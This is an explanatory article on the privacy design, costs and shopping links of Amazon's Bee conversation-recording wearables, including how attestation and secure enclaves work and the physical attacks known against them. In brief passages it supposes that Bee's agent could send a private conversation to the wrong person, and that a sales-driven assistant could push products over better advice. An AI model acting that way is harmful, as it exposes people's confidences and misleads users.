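Korshakov's estimate of ten million tokens a year works out to roughly 20,500 words a day, or about 144,000 words a week, which is longer than most novels. Korshakov said that people usually tell friends and family something extremely sensitive within their first week with the device, and that a reader could learn "virtually everything about the person" from that week alone. The record also includes the words of bystanders, who may not have a Bee account.

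Amazon says it can't read the conversations Bee records. That is plausible in normal operations, because Bee says it designed the system so that no employee can simply open a customer's transcripts. But the conversations are temporarily readable inside computers that Amazon owns, and the public can't yet check how well the protections work.

### What Amazon promises

In its October 2026 launch post, Amazon wrote that audio on all Bee devices "is never stored, cannot be accessed or shared". It also wrote that Bee processes audio in real time and then deletes it. These statements are consistent only if "stored" means saved for later, because a server has to hold audio in working memory at least briefly to transcribe it.

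In January 2026, Amazon wrote that nobody else, "not even Amazon or Bee", can read a customer's transcripts and summaries unless that customer shares them. It described this as a new layer of privacy added since it bought Bee, which suggests that Bee's staff previously had the technical means to read transcripts. Bee now advertises "encryption that only you control", but this overstates the customer's control because Amazon's servers receive the key for up to a week.

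A wearer can choose to share data by sending a summary to a colleague or by linking Bee to Alexa+, Amazon.com or email. In either case, some data leaves the protected system.

Amazon says customers can delete their transcripts, summaries and other personal data at any time. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reports that the app's settings menu also has an option to delete the whole account. Bee hasn't explained how quickly deleted text disappears from backups. If the only lasting encryption key is on the phone, destroying it would make every remaining copy unreadable, a method called crypto-shredding. This would work for a whole account, but it would work for a single conversation only if each conversation had its own key.

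### Why the text can't stay encrypted

Encryption scrambles data with a key, which is a long random number. A common length is 256 binary digits, which allows about 10^77 different keys, far too many to try. Anyone who has the key can turn the data back into readable text, so the protection depends on who has the key.

In a messaging app such as Signal, only the participants' devices have the keys, so the company's servers pass along text they cannot read. Bee can't use this arrangement because its language models run in the cloud and need readable text. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* says that cloud servers need unencrypted data to do anything useful with it, unless the operator uses resource-intensive methods of computing directly on encrypted data.

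One such technique, homomorphic encryption, has recently become fast enough to demonstrate. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) announced a language model that works entirely on encrypted data and produces two tokens a second. At that speed, a 150-word summary of about 200 tokens would take 100 seconds. If the model also read at two tokens a second, it would take almost four hours to read one day of a Bee wearer's conversations. Bee would also have to run speech recognition on encrypted data. The method would protect wearers far better than Bee's current design, but it is still too slow for this product.

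Another option is to run the models on the wearer's phone. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg considers local processing the baseline for anyone who wants AI in private conversations. Local processing would use more of the phone's battery, limit Bee to smaller models, and stop Bee's agent from working while the phone is off.

### How Bee Private Compute works

Bee Private Compute relies on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the server, including the software that administrators use to manage the machine. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that modern server processors can protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models need protection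 too, because the text passes through their memory.

In a discussion of Meta's technology, the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, says a system of this kind needs three properties: data must not leave the machine, the machine must run exactly the software the user expects, and the user's device must receive mathematical proof of this. The software matters because even a well-protected computer would not help if its program sent every transcript to an employee.

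Korshakov's 2026 talk is the most detailed public description of how Bee tries to meet these requirements.

**The key starts on the wearer's phone.** The iPhone or Android phone stores it, and Bee keeps no permanent copy. An employee or intruder who reached such a copy could decrypt everything. The encryption has no off switch, so nobody at Amazon can disable it for a particular customer.

**The phone checks the server.** Before releasing the key, the phone carries out attestation, a cryptographic check that the server is running exactly the software it is supposed to run. Without it, the phone could give the key to a server running any program at all. Korshakov said Bee's method was too complicated for the talk, but these systems commonly use a security chip that measures each piece of software as the server starts:

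new measurement = *H*(old measurement, *H*(next piece of software))

*H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number. Because each measurement includes the one before it, the final number identifies all the software the chip measured and the order in which it loaded. The chip signs this number together with a new random number from the phone, so a server can't pass the check by sending an old answer.

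**The phone looks for the software in a public log.** A correct measurement identifies the software, but it doesn't show that every customer gets the same version. Bee therefore records its software in a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but can't secretly delete from. It uses Sigstore, an open-source project for signing and recording software. To send one customer's data to a special version that copied transcripts, Amazon would first have to add that version to the log.

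Such logs typically arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. If a log has *n* entries, a phone needs only about log₂(*n*) hashes to confirm that an entry is present. For a million entries that is about 20, so the check is quick.

If the checks succeed, the phone sends its key to Bee's main service, which copies it to selected machines inside the protected system. These temporary copies let the agent keep working when the phone loses its connection.

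Bee runs its language models on its own servers because sending a transcript to another company's model would take readable text out of the protected system. The machines that run the models don't receive copies of the key, which reduces the number of places where someone could steal it, but they still process the conversations they summarize.

Amazon's servers must discard any key in their memory after seven days. Korshakov said 24 hours would be too short, because someone might not open their phone for a day and the agent would miss something. The limit helps people who stop using Bee or lose their phone. It helps regular users less, because their phones presumably supply the key again whenever the app connects, which would keep a copy in the servers' memory almost all the time.

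**A separate team approves the software.** Anyone who could change the approved software could get around every earlier step. At least one other Amazon team manages the transparency log and controls the signing keys, the secret numbers used to approve new versions. Bee builds the matching checks into its apps and servers, so its own engineers can't approve a change alone. Senior employees also have to sign off.

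That process is slow, so Bee splits its software into a base image, which contains the tools that measure everything else, and a manifest, which lists what a particular machine will run. Bee can then record a new manifest without rebuilding the base image.

Korshakov argued that these safeguards make a secret change "virtually impossible" at a company as large as Amazon. They should work well against a curious or dishonest engineer, but they are much weaker against a decision by Amazon's leadership, because both teams work for the same company.

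In the talk, Korshakov also gave a good reason for these extra precautions. As a startup, Bee was an ordinary customer of Amazon's cloud service, which has safeguards to keep Amazon out of customers' data. Korshakov said those safeguards were no longer enough once Bee was part of Amazon, so the team also had to protect the data from people inside the company.

### How much can outsiders check?

Anyone can look up Bee's software in the log, according to Korshakov. But an entry may show only that a version exists, not what it does. Bee gives auditors copies of its deployed software but doesn't release the full audit material. An outsider might therefore notice a new version without being able to tell whether it fixes a spelling mistake or copies transcripts.

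Korshakov promised to publish the attestation method "at some point", but Bee does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Its developer documentation does confirm a smaller part of the account, that Bee uses a private certificate authority. This means Bee issues its own certificates to prove its identity, whereas websites normally use certificates from outside companies. Korshakov said Bee's certificates contain the attestation results.

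Other companies have published more. In August, Ring (2026), Amazon's doorbell and camera business, released a technical paper about its new encryption system, so Amazon clearly can publish this kind of material. A much smaller company, sol pbc, went further for its AI journal. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) introduces a security paper that includes the known gaps the company is still trying to close. Before the journal sends anything, it checks signed evidence from the processor, the virtual machine's security module and the GPU. It compares this evidence with values in the open-source app, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version.

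Bee could do the same without revealing any customer data. Publishing the phone app's checking code would be especially useful, because outsiders could then see exactly which conditions a server must meet before it gets the key. Korshakov said that Bee's custom code is only about 20,000 lines, most of it for verifying attestation. Outside specialists could manage to review that much code.

It also matters who made the hardware that produces the proof. Schneier on Security describes confidential computing as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Bee uses EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, attestation on EC2 uses NitroTPM, Amazon's own technology. If Bee relies only on NitroTPM, Amazon is vouching for itself. AWS also offers machines with AMD's memory protection, which would involve a second company,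 but Korshakov did not say which Bee uses.

### Flaws in similar systems

Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it is free of bugs. The closest case is WhatsApp's Private Inference, which Meta built to let AI process users' private messages without Meta being able to read them. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch. Its post *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that compromised the privacy model, all of which Meta fixed. Eight were high-severity, according to TheNote's summary of the post.

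Some of the flaws involved information that the server loaded after the chip had taken its measurement, such as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. On many systems, such a setting can make an approved program load extra code. The measurement would still be correct, because the approved program hadn't changed, but the program would behave differently.

Another flaw concerned security updates. A phone that doesn't properly check whether a processor has the latest fixes may give the key to a machine with a known weakness. The sol pbc journal reads the version from the processor's own certificate and rejects versions that are too old. Bee may do this too, but its method isn't public.

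This audit is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes engineers make in such systems, but not that Bee has made them. Korshakov said that Bee works with outside auditors "all the time", and they may have found and fixed similar problems. Korshakov's claim would be easier to assess if Bee let the auditors publish even a short list of their findings, as Meta let Trail of Bits do.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that protected environments on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips could withstand a compromised operating system, but that someone with access to the hardware could break them cheaply. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard. The processor encrypted the data passing through the device, but the same data at the same memory location always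 produced the same encrypted text. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

Someone who obtains a chip's signing key can make an unprotected computer pass attestation. A phone would then release the wearer's key to a machine whose operator can read everything.

Locked doors and guards at a data center are normally a reasonable defense against this, but they don't help when the customer wants to keep out the company that owns the data center. dkg makes a similar argument about Meta, calling the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky against such a powerful adversary. The argument applies to Amazon too, although the exact weakness depends on Bee's hardware. Amazon has physical access to the chips if Bee uses AMD or Intel, and controls the technology that produces the proof if Bee uses NitroTPM.

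None of this makes it likely that Amazon is tampering with its servers to read customers' conversations. Doing so would require deliberate deception, several employees would probably know about it, and it would contradict public statements that regulators could enforce. But the research shows that it is too strong to say Amazon cannot read them. Bee's design makes access difficult and, if the log works, risky to hide.

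Researchers have reached similar conclusions about private messaging. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that protected environments are not enough to provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, also questions whether these environments solve the problem when they are on a company's servers. Both articles are about messaging policy, and neither tests Bee.

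### The phone as a weak point

Even if Bee's servers work perfectly, someone could still read the notes on an unlocked phone. A partner who knows the passcode could do this without breaking any encryption, and so could someone using spyware that captures the screen.

Users also have to place some trust in the phone app, because it stores the key and controls when to release it. An update could send the key somewhere else or skip the attestation check. Apple and Google distribute the app, but their reviews aren't designed to prove that it handles the key correctly. Korshakov did not explain how an outsider could check the app.

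Moving to a new phone raises a similar issue. Bee says wearers can take their accounts with them, so unless Bee encrypts the data again, the key must reach the new phone, perhaps through a backup or directly from the old phone. Bee hasn't described that route, and whoever controls it could get the key.

Wearers who export their data take on another risk, because Bee's programming interface accepts a bearer token, a long password-like string that works for anyone who has it. Someone who copied the token from a laptop could request the wearer's data without touching the phone. A developer should store the token as carefully as an email password.

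Encryption also can't stop Bee's own agent from misusing its legitimate access. An agent that can read a private conversation and send email could send it to the wrong person. Korshakov's solution is a sandbox, an environment that limits which data and actions an agent can reach and puts a layer between the agent and any change it tries to make elsewhere. In Korshakov's experience, every other attempt to restrain agents had failed.

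### Bee's privacy notice

Bee's privacy policy is less clear than its marketing. On 19 November 2026, the privacy page on Bee's website showed Amazon's general *Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 30 June. Its main clauses don't mention Bee, transcripts from wearables or encryption keys stored on phones.

They do give Amazon broad permission to use personal information, including to "develop or deploy our generative AI models and services". If Bee's encryption works as described, Amazon can't train a model on transcripts it can't read. But the general notice doesn't rule out such training, so customers have to rely on the encryption and on Amazon's public statements about Bee. Amazon could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says it will not use Bee conversations to train its models.

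In the notice, Amazon promises never to make its practices materially less protective of information it has already collected unless the affected customers consent. That promise is difficult to apply to Bee because the notice doesn't describe Bee's practices.

BGR reported that Bee's own notice, last updated on 2 September 2025, allowed Bee to collect voice patterns, health and fitness data, and location. Bee stated that it had not "sold" personal information in the previous 12 months, but had "shared" limited data with outside advertisers to make ads more relevant and measure their effect. BGR did not report that the shared data included transcripts. It isn't clear whether any of this older notice still applies.

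The 2025 notice also allowed Bee to share data with outside providers of "AI or machine learning services". This fits a common startup design of sending text to another firm's language model and displaying the answer. BGR doesn't name the providers or say exactly what Bee sent them. By the time of Korshakov's talk, Bee was running its own inference to keep readable text inside its system.

That is an improvement for new conversations, but it can't undo earlier sharing. People who used a Pioneer in 2025 may want to ask Bee which companies received their data and whether those companies deleted it.

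Bee promises Bee Pro subscribers "top AI models" but does not name them. If Korshakov's description still holds, these models must run inside Bee's protected system, so Bee could not use any model that requires sending text to another company's servers.

### Why some customers distrust Amazon

Much of the skepticism about Bee comes from Amazon's record with other devices that have microphones or cameras. BGR notes that human reviewers listened to some Alexa recordings to improve the service, and that Amazon let customers opt out only after a backlash.

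In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to delete some transcripts when parents asked. This is the most relevant case for Bee because it concerns the same two promises, that voice recordings will disappear and that customers can have transcripts deleted.

The FTC's case against Ring the same year concerned employees and contractors who could view customers' videos. Part of that conduct took place before Amazon bought Ring in 2018. Ring had to pay $5.8 million in refunds and improve its privacy protections. The case shows why, for Bee, denying employees the key is safer than giving them access and forbidding them to use it.

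Amazon disagreed with the FTC's claims about Alexa and Ring and denied breaking the law, but said it settled to put the matters behind it. Ring said it had dealt with the problems long before the FTC's investigation.

In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that let some Echo owners keep their voice recordings from going to the cloud, saying that Alexa's new generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power. Customers can still have their recordings deleted after three or 18 months, or choose not to save any, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. These options give customers reasonable control over storage, but they don't replace the old setting, because their recordings still have to go to the cloud.

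The Alexa change was public and may have affected few people, but it shows that a company can withdraw a privacy feature after customers have bought the hardware. Bee's encryption is mandatory, so there is no optional setting for Amazon to remove, but Amazon could redesign the whole system in a later update. The transparency log might reveal a change, although customers would probably learn more from a clear announcement.

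Amazon responds to privacy concerns about Bee mainly by pointing to its design. The company says privacy has been part of Bee from the beginning and points out that it added protection after buying Bee. This response deserves some weight because Amazon has tried to remove its own access to Bee recordings, whereas in the Alexa and Ring cases it had access and was supposed to limit how it used the recordings.

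### What could Amazon give a court?

Amazon's general notice allows it to release "account and other personal information" when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law. Bee must comply with a valid court order, but encryption should limit what Amazon can supply. The table shows the likely result if Bee works as Korshakov described.

| Information | What Amazon could probably provide |
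|---|---|
| Audio | Nothing, once Bee has deleted it |
| Transcripts and summaries | Encrypted copies that are unreadable without the key |
| Name, address and device order | Readable records, if the customer bought from Amazon |
| Bee Pro payments | Limited records, since Apple or Google handles the subscription |
| Connection times and internet addresses | Readable records, if Amazon keeps them |
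| Data sent to linked Amazon services | Possibly readable records, depending on the service |

Encryption usually hides a file's content but not its approximate size, so even the unreadable rows could reveal something. A large amount of new text on a Tuesday evening could suggest a long conversation, and an internet address could suggest where it took place. Amazon hasn't said whether Bee disguises these patterns.

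Ring's new system, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), offers a close comparison. Ring says it can provide encrypted footage and account information other than video in response to legal process, according to Slashdot's *Ring Says New Encryption Limits What It Can Give Police*. The cameras' encryption keys change every five minutes, and Ring deletes its copies after 24 hours, TechSpot reported.

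Bee's seven-day limit is looser, and Korshakov also didn't mention regular key changes. If one key protects a wearer's entire archive, anyone who obtained the key and the encrypted files could read years of conversations, whereas a single Ring key would unlock five minutes of video. *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) argued that even TAKE might add a "speed bump" but fell well short of the privacy people should demand from security cameras.

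When only a customer's phone has the keys, police have to take their warrant to the customer, as the EFF wrote in an earlier article about Ring. The customer then knows about the warrant and can object. This only partly applies to Bee, because its servers also have the key for up to seven days. Lawyers in a civil case could ask the wearer directly for transcripts, even if Amazon can't read them.

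A court might also order Amazon to change its software to copy a particular customer's conversations. Under Bee's design, the separate team would have to approve the new version and record it in the public log. If the team did, phones would presumably accept it like any other update. The log would show that a new version existed, but perhaps not its purpose.

US law is unsettled on whether a court can order a company to weaken its own security. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question.

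## What does Bee cost to use, and what does Amazon gain?

Bee encrypts every customer's notes, even for people who pay nothing beyond the price of the device. Most of the features that Amazon promoted at the launch, however, require a subscription. Bee compares its free tier, Bee Basic, with its paid tier, Bee Pro, as follows:

| Feature | Bee Basic | Bee Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing and summarizing conversations | Yes | Yes |
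| Storage | 14 days | Unlimited |
| Transcripts | No | Yes |
| Suggested to-dos | No | Yes |
| Daily summaries | No | Yes |
| Insights and patterns over time | No | Yes |
| Templates | No | Yes |
| Desktop app | No | Yes |
| Gmail, Outlook, calendar, photos and health data | No | Yes |
| Alexa+ and Amazon.com | No | Yes |

To-dos were a main feature of the launch, but new customers lose them after a 30-day free trial unless they pay. On Bee Basic, a summary might mention the dish soap in Amazon's example, but the wearer would have to open it and notice the mention.

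The 14-day limit also rules out much of what people might want from a memory aid. If a landlord promises on 1 December to fix the heating by Christmas, the summary will be gone by the middle of the month. Bee Basic suits someone who wants to read a meeting's summary the same evening and copy out anything important.

By the end of the trial, a customer may have 30 days of notes, and about half will be older than Bee Basic allows. Bee hasn't said whether it deletes the older notes immediately. Customers who don't plan to subscribe can avoid the risk of losing notes by saving the ones they need before the trial ends.

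People who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keep its original features for free, so an old $49.99 Pioneer does more without a subscription than a new $99.99 Eclipse. Bee ties the offer to the purchase of a Pioneer, and it is unclear whether owners who replace theirs with a Frontier would keep the free features.

### The cost over one and two years

After the trial, Bee Pro costs $11.99 a month or $99 a year. If the 30 free days count as one month, a customer who pays monthly and uses the device for *m* months spends:

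total cost = device price + $11.99 × (*m* − 1)

For a Frontier over one year, that is $74.99 + 11 × $11.99 = $206.88. On the annual plan, the customer pays $99 after the free month and another $99 a year later. These totals do not include tax:

| | Bee Frontier | Bee Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Bee Basic, any period | $74.99 | $99.99 |
| Bee Pro for one year, paid monthly | $206.88 | $231.88 |
| Bee Pro for one year, paid annually | $173.99 | $198.99 |
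| Bee Pro for two years, paid monthly | $350.76 | $375.76 |
| Bee Pro for two years, paid annually | $272.99 | $297.99 |

The subscription soon costs more than the hardware. A Frontier owner who pays monthly for two years spends 79% of the total on Bee Pro. The choice of plan changes the total by about $78 over that time, much more than the $25 price difference between the two devices.

The annual plan costs less than paying monthly for nine months or more. Paying monthly at first makes sense because reviewers' experiences vary so much. Customers can cancel at any time through Apple's or Google's app store and keep Bee Pro until the end of the billing period. Bee doesn't promise a refund for the unused part of a year. Someone who buys both devices probably needs only one subscription, since Bee says the plan unlocks the full experience "on your devices".

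The monthly price is lower than the one reported in 2025, when The Independent's *This AI wristband will listen to everything you say* listed the Pioneer at $49.99 plus $19 a month. Retail Dive described the subscription as still planned that summer, so it is unclear how many people ever paid $19.

Some customers may have to pay for Alexa+ too. Amazon includes it with Prime and charges everyone else $19.99 a month, according to a February 2026 update to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2025). A customer without Prime could pay $31.98 a month for Bee and Alexa+. Anyone can chat with Alexa+ for free at Alexa.com, but Amazon hasn't said whether Bee works there.

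### Asking Alexa about a conversation

Amazon says the wearer can ask Alexa+ for to-dos and insights, as well as meeting summaries and book recommendations. Bee suggests asking, "What are my Bee insights from yesterday?" This could help someone who is cooking, and especially someone who has trouble reading a phone screen.

Amazon offers Alexa+ on hundreds of millions of devices, including Echo speakers, and through the Alexa app and Alexa.com. It has not listed which of these can answer questions about Bee. *Amazon Unveils Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse AI Devices Starting at $74.99* (Levytam, 2026) confirms that linking Bee to Alexa+ requires a separate subscription.

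Anyone in the room can hear Alexa's spoken answers, and a guest or child could ask for the wearer's insights. Amazon could block such requests with voice ID, an optional Alexa feature that learns to recognize a customer's voice, but it is unclear whether the Bee link uses it. A wearer who shares a home can check by having someone else ask.

### How a remark becomes a shopping suggestion

If a wearer with Bee Pro has opted in to the Amazon.com link and tells a friend that the dish soap has run out, Amazon's homepage or Bee's phone and desktop apps can later recommend dish soap. Amazon doesn't describe automatic orders, so the wearer still decides whether to buy anything.

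Amazon hasn't published the steps in between. Most likely, a language model inside Bee's protected system finds the product in the transcript, and Bee sends some description of it to Amazon.com. The store's recommendation software then looks for matching items, perhaps considering the customer's past purchases.

At least some data has to leave the protected system for this to work. Amazon's store servers build the homepage, and they must receive some signal from a conversation to show that customer dish soap because of it. At minimum, that signal would be a product or category tied to the customer's account.

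How much Bee sends beyond an item's name matters because the words "dish soap" reveal little, but the full sentence might include who is coming to dinner and why. Amazon writes that Bee can surface "items you mention", while Bee writes that it uses "insights from your life" to suggest things the customer might need. The second description is broader because it could cover items Bee infers a customer might buy, such as a heating pad for someone who says their back hurts.

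Neither Amazon nor Bee publishes instructions for turning off the shopping link, and Bee's features FAQ doesn't cover it. The control is presumably in the Bee app. Canceling Bee Pro should also end the link, because Bee Basic doesn't include it.

Neither step would necessarily erase the data Amazon.com has already received. Amazon's store has an Improve Your Recommendations page, where customers can uncheck items to stop them from influencing recommendations. It is unclear whether products from Bee conversations appear there, or whether deleting a conversation in Bee also removes the suggestions it produced.

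### Where linked data goes

Each link sends different information out of the protected system. The second column of this table lists the minimum information each feature must send out to work as Amazon describes.

| Linked service | What leaves the protected system | Whose terms then apply | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | The summary, to-do or other answer that Alexa reads out | Amazon's, for Alexa | Whether Alexa receives more than the answer |
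| Amazon.com | A product or category tied to an account | Amazon's, for its store | Whether any of the conversation goes with it |
| Gmail | Email drafts that Bee writes | Google's | How much of a conversation Bee puts in a draft |
| Google Calendar | Event details and invitations | Google's | Whether Bee adds notes to an event |
| Outlook | Email drafts and events | Microsoft's | The same points as for Gmail and Google Calendar |

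Much of the data exchanged with email and calendar services goes to Bee, which reads messages and events to find what is important. Google or Microsoft still holds the originals under its own terms. The only privacy notice on Bee's website that could cover Bee's copies is Amazon's general one, which doesn't mention them.

Bee sends data to the wearer's connected accounts when it writes something there. If the wearer in the café example lets Bee draft the email to Tom, the draft is saved in Gmail and may include details of a conversation Google had no other record of. Tom also gets those details once the wearer sends the email, so the draft is worth reading first. The wearer can later withdraw Bee's access in their Google or Microsoft account settings, but that doesn't delete what Bee has already copied.

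The Alexa+ link is harder to assess. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), the company "records, processes, and retains" Alexa Interactions to provide, personalize and improve its services. Alexa Interactions include the responses customers get through Alexa, which would appear to cover a Bee summary that Alexa reads aloud. Amazon could therefore keep a readable copy of text that it otherwise says it can't read. It may treat Bee's answers differently, but the terms don't mention Bee. Amazon advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they don't want the company to use it in these ways.

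Information shared with Alexa may also reach Amazon's store. In May 2026, Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping, an assistant that combines a customer's shopping history with their Alexa conversations. Amazon says that conversations and preferences "flow in both directions" between Alexa and its store. In one of its examples, a parent talks with Alexa on an Echo and chooses a homemade volcano for a school science fair. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for supplies, and the app already has a record of the volcano project. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, the assistant's memory also includes conversations from Fire tablets and Fire TV.

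Even if a wearer refuses the Amazon.com link, asking Alexa to read out yesterday's summary could therefore let that summary influence what Amazon recommends. Amazon hasn't said whether it excludes Bee's answers from this exchange. Until it does, people who don't want their conversations to affect those recommendations should probably leave both links off.

Wearers who use the Alexa+ link can at least check some of the results. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* reports that the shopping assistant relies heavily on Amazon keeping customers' history across devices, and that customers can review and manage their interactions in the Alexa Privacy Dashboard or ask Alexa what information it has about them.

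### How Amazon could make money from Bee

The subscription is the most visible source of income, but it would need a huge number of customers to matter to Amazon. A million people on the annual plan would pay $99 million a year, before any commission for Apple and Google. Amazon's subscription revenue was running at about $47 billion a year when it agreed to buy Bee, so that $99 million would add roughly 0.2%.

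Shopping may not earn Amazon more per wearer than the $99 subscription does. If Amazon kept ten cents of every extra dollar a wearer spent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the wearer would have to spend an extra $990 a year to match the subscription. Many shopping suggestions would also lead to purchases the wearer would have made on Amazon anyway.

Advertising could change that calculation, because brands pay to appear in front of people who are about to buy. Mozilla Foundation's speaker review *Amazon Echo Pop* argues that Amazon doesn't need to sell personal information because it can use it in its own retail and advertising business. That is compatible with Amazon's statement that it is not in the business of selling customers' information. Amazon hasn't said whether brands can pay to appear among Bee's suggestions. Paid placement would make those suggestions less useful to the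 wearer.

Bee could also help Amazon remain the store where people start shopping. If customers ask another company's AI to find a product, that company learns what they want before Amazon does and can influence where they buy it. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, reported that Amazon blocked Meta's AI shopping agent from its store in September and that ads and search had become key issues in talks to end the block. The dispute doesn't involve Bee, but it shows how much Amazon cares about other companies coming between it and its customers.

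Bee also gives people another reason to use Alexa+. Its team wrote in January 2026 that joining Amazon was a chance to reach customers through "experiences already woven into their lives". If people get used to asking Alexa about their day, they may be less likely to switch to another assistant or cancel Prime. Keeping customers seems at least as plausible a motive as shopping, though Amazon has published no figures for either.

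### A convenience, or a new source of buying signals?

The shopping link can be seen as an optional convenience. Suggestions appear only after the wearer buys a device, pays for Bee Pro and opts in, which is far more deliberate than most online advertising. Someone who buys most of their household goods from Amazon might reasonably prefer a suggestion for dish soap to forgetting to buy it.

Two of Amazon's choices support this view. It built a system to keep itself from reading conversations, though leaving them readable would have been easier and cheaper. It also limited the shopping link to paying subscribers. A company that mainly wanted data about what people plan to buy would probably have offered the link to everyone for free. But the paid launch may just be a cautious first step, and Amazon could still make the link free for everyone later.

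Critics see the link as a way for Amazon to learn things it never could before. *Amazon's new Bee AI device can turn every conversation into a shopping opportunity*, an opinion piece for TechRadar (Schwartz, 2026), gives the examples of a sore back, a strange noise in the car and a child's new interest in dinosaurs. People mention such things to friends long before they search for a product, and often they never search at all. Combined with a customer's purchase history, these details could give Amazon a much more intimate picture of their life.

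This objection applies even if Bee deletes the audio, because a store can recommend products knowing only that someone's back hurts. Schwartz acknowledges that the link is optional and that Amazon hasn't said it will turn every complaint into a recommendation. The concern is that the link gives Amazon an obvious way to do so.

Amazon also has a conflict of interest. The best advice for a sore back may be to rest or see a doctor, and a noisy car needs a mechanic, but a store has a reason to make its assistant suggest a product instead. The assistant could end up doing this without anyone at Amazon intending it, for example if Amazon judged the feature by how many suggestions led to a sale and adjusted the software accordingly.

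The evidence so far suggests that the first view better describes what Amazon has built. The second view fairly describes Amazon's incentives, which will remain if the product changes. Amazon could answer much of the criticism by publishing a list of exactly what the link sends to its store and promising to ask customers again before adding to it.

### When a friend mentions a product

Amazon hasn't clarified whether something a bystander says can trigger a suggestion. Its phrase "items you mention" implies that only the wearer's words count, but Bishop describes the feature as working on products "people mention" in everyday conversations, and Bee's phrase "insights from your life" could cover anyone the wearer talks to.

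Bee's software can keep the name of a product that a bystander mentioned. Amazon's example of the book "your friend suggested" works only if it does. There is good reason to allow this, since many wearers would like to find a friend's recommendation again.

Even a rule that only the wearer's words count would sometimes fail, because the software can mistake one speaker for another, as Song's Pioneer did at a restaurant table.

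Neither Amazon nor Bee describes building a shopping profile of the bystander, but the suggestions in the wearer's account could still reveal what the bystander said. If a friend confides that she is pregnant and talks about strollers, strollers could appear on the wearer's Amazon homepage, and anyone who shares that account might guess why. The wearer's opt-in doesn't show that the friend agrees, and she has no account in which to refuse. *Amazon’s new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports a related criticism from Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, that Bee's consent prompt reaches only the wearer.

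A reviewer could test this for the price of a Frontier, using the free trial and a new Amazon account. They would choose 20 unusual products, pick ten at random, and have a friend mention those ten in conversation while the wearer says nothing about them. Nobody would search for any of the 20 online. Suppose six of the products then appeared as suggestions, and the friend had mentioned all six. If the friend's remarks had no effect, the probability of that pattern would be:

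C(10, 6) / C(20, 6) = 210 / 38,760 ≈ 0.5%

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* products from *n*. Such a result would be strong evidence that bystanders' remarks can trigger suggestions. If no suggestions appeared, the reviewer would need to repeat the test with the wearer mentioning the products, to check that the feature was working at all.

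## What protects the people around the wearer?

A friend who mentions a pregnancy near a Bee device has no app, account or settings of her own. Her main protection is the wearer's good judgment, which Bee supports with a light, a timer and a reminder. Encryption also helps keep her words from outsiders, but the wearer can still read them.

| Safeguard | How it works | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
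| Indicator light | On during capture, off otherwise | The wearer, and anyone who sees it and knows what it means |
| Automatic shutoff | Stops capture after a set period of silence | Nobody directly, but it limits accidental recording |
| Permission reminder | Prompts the wearer when a recording starts | The wearer |

### The recording light

When Song wore a Pioneer in early 2025, it showed no light while recording and a red one when muted. Maria de Lourdes Zollo, Bee's chief executive, attributed the missing light to battery life. By January 2026, Amazon was describing a green recording light. According to Bee's user guide, the Pioneer's light is now green during recording and off otherwise. This is a clear improvement, because an unlit device used to mean that it might be recording.

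The battery explanation was plausible for a light that stays on. A small indicator light might draw 2 milliamps, which over the 160 hours that Bee gives as the Pioneer's battery life would use 320 milliamp-hours, more than many fitness bands' batteries hold. But a light that flashes for a twentieth of a second every two seconds is on only 2.5% of the time and would use about 8 milliamp-hours. The current and flash timing are typical values, not Bee's own. Bee still advertised a seven-day battery after it introduced the green light, so the extra power use seems to have been manageable.

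The light helps only if people see and understand it. BGR pointed out that it isn't immediately visible, especially on a wrist, where a sleeve can cover it. Leo Laporte, a podcast host who wears a Pioneer, said it "fools people" because it looks like a Fitbit (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 807 transcript*, 2025). The light's color may add to the confusion, since many fitness trackers shine a green light on the skin to measure pulse.

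Amazon says Eclipse also has a visible light. The device sits on the back of the phone, so the light may face the table when the phone lies screen up. People on the other end of a phone call can't see the light, and neither can a blind person in the room.

In a group, the light has to reach everyone. If each person has a probability *p* of noticing and understanding it, and they do so independently, the probability that all *n* people do is:

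*p*ⁿ

If each of five people has an 80% chance of noticing the light, the chance that all five notice it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is only an illustration, and one person who notices might tell the others. Still, even if most people notice the light, someone at the table could often be unaware of it.

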